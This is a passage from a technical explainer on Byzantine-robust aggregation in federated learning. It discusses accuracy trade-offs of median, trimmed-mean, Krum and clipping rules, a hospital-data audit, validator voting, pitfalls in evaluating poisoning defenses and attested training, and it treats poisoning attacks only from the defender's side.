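| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |

The test images have the same imbalance, so the two most common digits make up about 75% of them and the three most common about 87%. An accuracy of 80.4% therefore means that the model learned only two or three digits, as Karimireddy and colleagues report.

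Rules that select whole updates have a similar bias. When honest updates form two clusters, Krum and rules like it choose from the larger one, and *BOBA* (2022) notes that this biases the result even without attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, shown in the last column, as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in pairs, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less from one another than the updates do. But one attacker corrupts its whole pair, so the share of corrupted inputs can double. Bucketing also does not guarantee that rare classes affect the result. In the example with 20 participants, at most three of the ten pairs include someone with sevens, so the median is still 0. In the experiment, the median reached 95.6%, but a model that recognized only the five most common digits could score at least that much.

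### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. In the earlier example of 90 participants who send 0 and ten who send 1, a rule that tolerates ten attackers has to return 0. If all 100 are honest, the true average is 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01, which is 0.11 times the spread of the updates (0.09).

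In general, with n participants and a rule that tolerates f̂ attackers, this ratio is

f̂ / (n − f̂)

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists this as Yang and colleagues' lower limit for any rule. The trimmed mean reaches the limit exactly. The coordinate-wise median has a worst-case ratio of 0.96 with 100 participants, and the geometric median's is 1. Both medians tolerate any minority of attackers, so their worst-case error is high however few attackers the server expects.

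Small groups fare worse. Tolerating a single attacker gives a ratio of 0.01 among 100 participants, 0.20 among six and 0.33 among four.

Yang and colleagues also prove that more training does not remove the error. Suppose all 100 participants' losses have the same curvature, but the ten unusual participants' losses are lowest at 1 and the other 90 are lowest at 0. The 90 send identical gradients in every round, so the rule must output that gradient, and the model settles at 0 instead of 0.1.

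These results describe the worst case, in which all the unusual participants fall on the same side. If five of the ten sent −1 instead of 1, the average would be 0, and ignoring all ten would do no harm.

### Assuming too many or too few attackers

The server has to choose f̂ without knowing the actual number of attackers, f. Chen and colleagues prove that if f̂ is at least f, the robustness constant κ cannot be lower than

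f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

They also prove that Krum with nearest-neighbor mixing comes within a constant factor of this limit, although the proven factor is 84. With 100 participants and 10 attackers, the limit is 0.125 if the server assumes 10 attackers, 0.29 if it assumes 20, and 0.8 if it assumes 40.

If f̂ is too low, the error may be unbounded. Suppose three attackers each send the value one million and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. One of the attackers' values remains in the average. The coordinate-wise median does not have this problem, since it has no f̂ to set.

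Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 participants who trained a neural network on small color photographs. The attackers sent random numbers. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score 10%.

| Attackers assumed | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
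| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When there were no attackers, defending against them lowered performance by less than three percentage points if participants had similar data, and by up to 22 points if their data were very different.

With four attackers and very different data, assuming five attackers lost about five points, while assuming three ruined the model. The kind of attack probably contributed to this, because the attackers sent random numbers much larger than honest updates, which do great damage if even one gets through. About one time in eight, all four attackers' values for a parameter lie on the same side of the honest ones, and dropping only three from that end leaves one in the average. Moderate values would each do less harm if they got through, so underestimating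 the number of attackers who send them might be less disastrous.

When participants' data differed greatly and the trimmed mean was configured for four attackers, the model was more accurate with four attackers present (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). The trimmed mean keeps eight of the 16 values for each parameter, so it discards half of the honest values when there are no attackers. When four attackers send random numbers, those numbers usually make up four of the eight discarded values, so eight of the 12 honest values are kept. Discarding honest updates therefore seems to have done more harm than losing four participants' data.

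### An audit of hospital data

Most of these experiments divide standard image collections artificially among participants. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used medical datasets that keep the original division between institutions. It is a single-author preprint and uses only linear models, which made it feasible to run more than 54,000 training runs. The three tasks were

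- diagnosing heart disease, with four hospitals that had between 30 and 199 training patients each;
- predicting the survival of breast cancer patients, with six regions that had between 40 and 248;
- classifying skin images, with six centers that had between 351 and 9,930 training images.

For skin images, the centers trained only a linear classifier on features that a fixed, pretrained network extracted from each image.

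The table gives scores when all institutions were honest and had equal weight, and the server guarded against one attacker. Heart disease is scored by accuracy, breast cancer by the percentage of patient pairs ranked in the right order of survival, and skin images by accuracy averaged over lesion types.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
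| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| MultiKrum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Krum and MultiKrum need at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, so they are not valid for the four heart hospitals. With four participants, the trimmed mean keeps the two middle values, so it is the same as the median.

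Clipping barely harmed honest participants on any task, probably because it shortens unusual updates instead of ignoring them. However, Malkani chose the clipping threshold using validation runs and the distances between honest updates, which is easier than choosing one when attackers may be present.

Malkani also measured each institution's influence on the model. The median-type rules and clipping tended to give less influence to institutions whose updates were far from the others, regardless of size. For skin images, the largest center had more than half of the data, but under the median its influence was only 0.48 times an equal share, while the smallest center's was more than 1.5 times. The smallest center's accuracy on its own images was also higher under the geometric median (91.3%) than under plain averaging (76.6%).

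Krum never selected the largest skin center's update. For breast cancer, it selected Canada's update more than four times as often as it would have if it had selected every center equally, although Canada had only 40 of the 866 training patients.

In the heart data, all the robust rules discounted the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients, and most of these rules scored higher than plain averaging. Discounting an unusual participant can therefore help if its updates are mostly noise.

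Average accuracy can also hide harm to one hospital. Malkani tested a mild attack in which one heart hospital sent values one standard deviation from the average of the honest hospitals' values. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points of accuracy under the median but only 0.3 points, within the measurement's uncertainty, under plain averaging.

### Separating lost data from the attack

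When a large hospital attacks, the model suffers from the malicious updates and also from the absence of that hospital's honest data. Even a perfect filter could prevent only the harm from the malicious updates. Malkani separated the two with a leave-out control, which compares three runs of the same rule:

1. All hospitals are honest.
2. The hospital in question is absent and the others are honest.
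3. The hospital attacks.

The difference between runs 1 and 2 is the loss from missing data, and the difference between runs 2 and 3 is the damage from the attack. The remaining hospitals train on the same batches in the same order in all three runs, except under an attack that uses random noise. The table shows the results when the largest skin center attacked, averaged over several attacks, with all centers weighted equally. The last column is the sum of the others.

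| Rule | Score without attack | Change from missing data | Change from the attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6 | −10.6 | −8.5 | 30.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 | 33.0 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | −7.7 | −3.3 | 33.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | −9.1 | −2.3 | 35.1 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 | 36.1 |
| MultiKrum | 48.0 | −13.5 | +2.0 | 36.5 |
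| Krum | 23.2 | −7.2 | +5.7 | 21.7 |

The two medians, the trimmed mean and clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points to missing data and 2.3 to 3.8 to the attack. Without the control, the whole loss would have looked like a failure of the defense. Krum and MultiKrum fell outside these ranges, and both did better with the attacker present than with the center absent. Malkani explains that MultiKrum normally drops another center's update, but keeps it when it rejects the malicious one instead. Krum still had the lowest score despite its gain.

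The coordinate-wise median scored 2.5 points higher than plain averaging under attack but 5.3 points lower without an attack. Clipping scored 5.6 points higher than plain averaging under attack and only 0.2 points lower without one.

The loss from missing data also depends on the aggregation rule. On skin images, the median lost less than plain averaging, partly because it had made little use of the largest center's data. On the heart task, the median lost more, dropping 19.1 points without Cleveland, the largest hospital, while plain averaging dropped 8.2. With three hospitals left, the median uses only the middle value for each parameter. Malkani attributes all 19.1 points to the missing data, but some of that loss probably comes from filtering in such a small group.

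### Weighting by data size

Giving larger institutions more weight is common in federated learning, and it improved plain averaging on all three tasks, including by 5.2 points on skin images. But combining this weighting with a median can give one participant complete control.

The weighted median of a parameter is always the value sent by the largest skin center, because that center had 53.4% of the training images and so more than half the weight. To find the median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights until the total reaches half. If the largest center sends 5 and all the others send 1, the others' weights add up to only 46.6%, so the total passes half at 5. If the others send 9 instead, the largest center's value comes first and its weight alone passes half, so the median is again 5.

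The joint model was just one center's model, even though every center was honest. Another center's accuracy on its own images was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. When the largest center attacked, the joint model did no better than guessing.

Weighted clipping did not give the center complete control, and it scored 54.6 without an attack. But the center still outweighed all the others combined, and its attack lowered the score by 16.1 points more than the loss of its data alone. Weighting can also do harm when nobody has a majority. On the breast cancer task, the largest region had 28.6% of the patients, and weighting increased the damage from its attack by 2.2 to 7.6 points under every robust rule that uses weights.

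The trimmed mean and MultiKrum avoided most of this damage on skin images because Malkani applied the weights only after these rules had discarded suspicious values or updates. The largest center's attack lowered performance by 3.0 points with the trimmed mean and 1.7 points with MultiKrum. All these results depend on hospitals reporting their sizes truthfully, and an attacker could increase its weight by claiming more patients than it has.

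### The cost of staying out

Malkani also tested each leave-out model on patients from the hospital that had been left out. Leaving a hospital out lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 percentage points for heart disease (Hungary, under the weighted trimmed mean) and up to 42.0 points for skin images. The largest drop for breast cancer was 14.9 points, for Europe, but Europe's test data included only two deaths.

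Under the weighted median, the five smaller skin centers lost at most 0.7 points by staying out. Their data had no effect on the joint model, so they gained nothing by contributing.

These figures differ from the learning potential that Raynal and Troncoso define, which compares joint training with local-only training. Malkani's comparison assumes that a hospital outside the collaboration uses a model the others trained without its data. A model trained on Hungary's own 172 training patients might fit its patients much better than one trained only on other hospitals' patients. The 34.4 points therefore measure how much Hungary's data improved the joint model for Hungarian patients, but not how much Hungary would lose by training alone.

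## Designing and testing a robust aggregator

A hospital deciding whether to join a collaboration needs to know how well its model would perform if it trained alone, and how well it would perform if the hospital joined and someone attacked. A group that plans to train together can measure both in a pilot run, with honest members playing the attacker. The results also help the group choose an aggregator.

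### Four steps

1. Decide which errors are unacceptable. Raynal and Troncoso suggest that a risk of manipulation may be acceptable in advertising but not in health care or driving. An advertiser may care only about the average error. A hospital also needs a limit for each condition, because a model with a low average error can still miss every case of one disease.
2. Measure three error rates for each participant: with local-only training, with plain averaging when nobody attacks, and with the robust aggregator under the strongest attacks available. A participant should join only if the third is lower than the first.
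3. Count the test examples for each class and for each rare case that matters. In the skin-image data that Malkani used, several centers had no images of some rare lesion types, so the score for the worst-served center covers only types with at least five test images there. It provides no information about the others.
4. Choose a form of protection that suits the available data.

| What the participants have | Suitable protection | What can still go wrong |
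|---|---|---|
| Test data for every class | Testing the effect of updates class by class | Attacks on subgroups that nobody measures |
| A small trusted dataset at the server | Weighting updates by their similarity to the server's own, as in FLTrust | The dataset may be biased or lack a class |
| An honest majority with similar data | Clipping or the trimmed mean | Errors on cases that few participants have |
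| None of these | Local-only training, or tests by other participants | No benefit from others' data, or dishonest test results |

Some aggregators need more participants than a small group has. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, or seven for a single attacker. Malkani's medical data come from FLamby, a collection of seven datasets with only two to six institutions each, which is too few for Bulyan. If two of six hospitals are attackers, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values and becomes the median. If two of four are attackers, there is no honest majority and no standard rule works.

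### Three participants, three decisions

In this invented example, ten institutions want a model that recognizes ten equally common conditions. They train without a server, so each has its own model and runs its own checks. They assume at most one attacker and agree that a model may miss at most 30% of the cases of any condition, even under attack.

The table gives the average share of cases missed, with the worst condition's share in parentheses. Hospital A decides first, and the collaborative results for B and C come from runs without A.

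| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data | 50,000 scans, ten conditions | 3,000 scans, ten conditions | 200 scans, two conditions |
| Local-only training | 6% (10%) | 18% (35%) | 82% (100%) |
| Plain averaging, no attack | 5% (9%) | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) |
| Robust aggregator, worst attack | 7% (11%) | 9% (12%) | 15% (70%) |

Hospital A trains alone. Collaboration would save it one percentage point if nobody attacked and cost it one point if someone did.

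Hospital B joins because collaboration halves its average error even under attack. It must also confirm that its model meets the 30% limit, so it tests the model on 100 scans of each condition that it kept out of training and filtering. By Hoeffding's inequality, all ten measured error rates are within about 17 percentage points of the true rates with 95% confidence, so the worst true rate is at most 29%.

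Clinic C would reduce its average error from 82% to 15% by joining, so it passes the comparison in the second step. But the attacker has ruined the model for one of the eight conditions that C has never seen, and the model misses 70% of those cases, so C should not use it for diagnosis. If the model were used to choose advertisements and only the average mattered, C would join.

C could not have measured these rates itself, because it has no test scans for eight of the conditions. Another institution, such as B, would have to test C's model in the pilot run, and C would have to trust the results.

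B and C might do better to ask A for its finished model, which misses only 6% of cases. B could test that model before using it, but C would again have to trust someone else.

### Voting on a model

C could ask several institutions to test its model, so that it doesn't depend on the honesty of one. They could vote as in *BaFFLe*, which adds four steps to each round of federated learning:

1. The server sends the new joint model to a few randomly chosen participants, the validators, along with a history of recently accepted models.
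2. For each class, a validator measures how many of its examples of that class the model gets wrong, and how many other examples the model wrongly assigns to the class.
3. The validator compares the change in these error rates with the changes between earlier models. If the latest change is unusually large, it votes to reject the new model.
4. If at least q validators vote to reject, the server goes back to the previous model.

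The server only needs the combined update, so the scheme also works when encryption hides the individual updates.

Dishonest validators can vote to accept a poisoned model, or block training by voting to reject clean ones. The quorum q therefore has to be larger than the number of liars, but no larger than the number of honest validators who recognize an attack. If two of ten validators are liars and half of the eight honest ones recognize the attack, a quorum of three or four works. If four are liars and half of the six honest ones recognize the attack, no quorum works, because it would have to be at least five to keep the liars from blocking training and at most three to reject the poisoned model.

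In general, if a share ρ of the honest validators misses the attack, the scheme can tolerate fewer than

(1 − ρ) · n / (2 − ρ)

liars among n validators. *BaFFLe* gives this limit as 3.33 out of ten for ρ = 0.5. The formula ignores honest validators who reject clean models by mistake. If half of them did so, no quorum would work even without liars.

The experiments used small color photographs, 100 participants, ten validators per round and a quorum of five. A single attacker replaced the joint model with one that classified cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. No validator had such pictures, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on other pictures. With a history of 20 earlier changes, the validators rejected every poisoned model and 2% to 3% of clean ones. A server testing alone also caught every poisoned model but rejected 11% to 19% of clean ones. On handwritten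 characters, a history of 20 changes was enough to stop every attack, but a history of ten stopped none.

These attacks were sudden. A slower attacker would change the error rates only slightly in each round, and each accepted model would be added to the history used to judge the next one. The experiments do not show whether validators would detect such an attack.

In the invented example, suppose four honest institutions have scans of the condition under attack. If they vote on C's model with a quorum of two, three or four, they can reject the poisoned model, and the attacker alone cannot block training. C can then join even though it cannot check eight conditions itself. If only B has such scans, no quorum works, because the attacker's vote counts as much as B's.

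### Filters that use both distance and behavior

Raynal and Troncoso are probably right that combining a distance limit with a behavior test on local data does not resolve the conflict between robustness and learning when a participant has no data on a condition. An update that slightly damages the model on only that condition passes both checks. But the distance limit still slows the attack, which gives participants with data on the condition more time to correct the model. The behavior test cannot slow it, so a combined filter can restrict the attacker more than a behavior test alone, even if it cannot keep out every malicious update.

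The learnable weights of Parsa and colleagues also draw on both kinds of information. After a trial step, the server changes the weight of participant i by

β · (α · gᵢ·ḡ − ℓᵢ)

where gᵢ is the participant's gradient, ḡ is the weighted average of all gradients at the trial model, ℓᵢ is the loss that the participant reports there, and α and β are step sizes. The server then keeps the s participants with the highest weights.

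Suppose α = 0.1, and a hospital with unusual patients has a loss of 0.9 and a gradient product gᵢ·ḡ of 2. The expression in parentheses is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. For an attacker with a product of only 1 who reports a loss of 0, it is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If both start with the same weight, the server is more likely to exclude the hospital than the attacker.

Parsa and colleagues allow for false losses in their theory, and the limit on each weight keeps any one participant from dominating. But choosing s still requires an estimate of the number of attackers. Parsa and colleagues tested the method themselves, on two datasets and against five attacks. An independent test should include attackers who combine false losses with plausible gradients, and participants who lack some of the classes.

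### How tests make defenses look better

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that propose defenses against poisoning. Nearly half used IID data, and almost 40% tested only simple attacks such as random numbers, false labels or reversed signs.

They also tested the trimmed mean with 20% attackers, using an attack designed against it. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.7%, so a test on MNIST alone would have suggested that the defense works well. Accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on the more varied handwritten characters of FEMNIST, and from 82% to 50% on small color photographs.

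Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined how researchers divide data among participants. With the trimmed mean and images of clothing, dividing the data much less evenly lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack. A stronger attack, which the attackers adapted to the data in every round, lowered it further to 51%.

Some divisions of data that researchers call non-IID are fairly easy to defend. One common method puts participants into groups and gives each group a larger share of one class, so data differ between groups but are very similar within them. Even with the most uneven division of this kind, accuracy was 75% under the attack that lowered it to 59% in the other experiment. The digit data in the FLTrust experiments were divided this way, so those results may be too optimistic for participants who all have different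 data.

A defense can also fail once attackers know how it works. FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from its previous one and the latest change in the joint model, then removes participants whose updates differ too much from the predictions. Khan and colleagues designed attackers who send the predicted update plus a shift about as large as a typical prediction error. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed all the attackers. In one MNIST test with 20% attackers, it missed all of them and removed 45% of the honest participants. These detection rates do not measure how much such small shifts harmed the model.

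Another problem with small groups is that an attack designed for larger ones may do nothing. In the well-known attack "A Little Is Enough", malicious participants send updates shifted from the honest average by a number of standard deviations that depends on the size of the group. Malkani points out that with four or six hospitals and one attacker, the usual formula gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the average itself and any aggregator would pass the test. Malkani instead used a shift of one standard deviation and let every hospital play the attacker in turn. A pilot should do the same, since the damage depends on which hospital attacks. It should also include runs without the attacking hospital, to separate the harm of the attack from the loss of that hospital's data.

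Slow training can make a defense seem more necessary than it is. About 40% of the papers had participants send a single gradient per round instead of training for longer between exchanges. In an earlier MNIST experiment with single gradients, an attack over 2,000 rounds lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues trained for longer between exchanges, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered this only to 96% because attackers had far fewer rounds to do damage.

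Only 4% of the papers reported results for individual participants. Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the color photographs from every class but one. Under attack, the trimmed mean's overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% it reached on the balanced data, but its accuracy averaged across the ten classes was only 27%. It reached 64% on the common class and averaged about 23% on the other nine.

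These experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so a defense that passes them may still allow a backdoor. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) similarly recommends that practical tests use realistic numbers of attackers, combine several kinds of heterogeneity, and also measure how useful the model is.

### Controlling who takes part and what they run

A group can also reduce the risk of poisoning without evaluating updates, by admitting only known institutions and checking their identities. This stops one attacker from registering as several participants, which makes the assumed maximum number of attackers more credible.

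In very large systems, the difficulty of controlling enough devices provides some protection. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 340,000 users of a programming forum. When fewer than 2% of users were malicious, an untargeted attack had no effect even on plain averaging. An attacker would need nearly 7,000 accounts to reach 2%.

Even when identities are checked, honest institutions can send corrupted updates. Malkani lists hardware faults, badly calibrated scanners, mismatched labels and hacked hospital computers as possible causes. Suppose each of six hospitals has an independent 5% chance of such a failure during training. The probability of at least one failure is about 26%, and of two or more about 3%, so an aggregator that tolerates one bad participant would be enough in about 97% of training runs. But failures may not be independent. If all six hospitals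 install the same faulty software, they will all send corrupted updates, and the aggregator will have no majority of correct updates to rely on.

Attested training restricts participants to an agreed program. A secure processor in each participant's computer signs a statement identifying the program that produced the update, and the server rejects updates from any other program. If the hardware is secure, this prevents attacks that send arbitrary numbers, such as the state-override attack. RoFL's cryptographic proofs show only that an update's norm is within a set limit.

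Attackers can still run the agreed program on falsified data. Khan and colleagues consider such attackers much weaker than those who can change updates directly, but falsified examples can be enough to insert a backdoor on rare inputs. Outside experts could compare a sample of each hospital's labels with the original scans, but the hospital would have to show them patient data.
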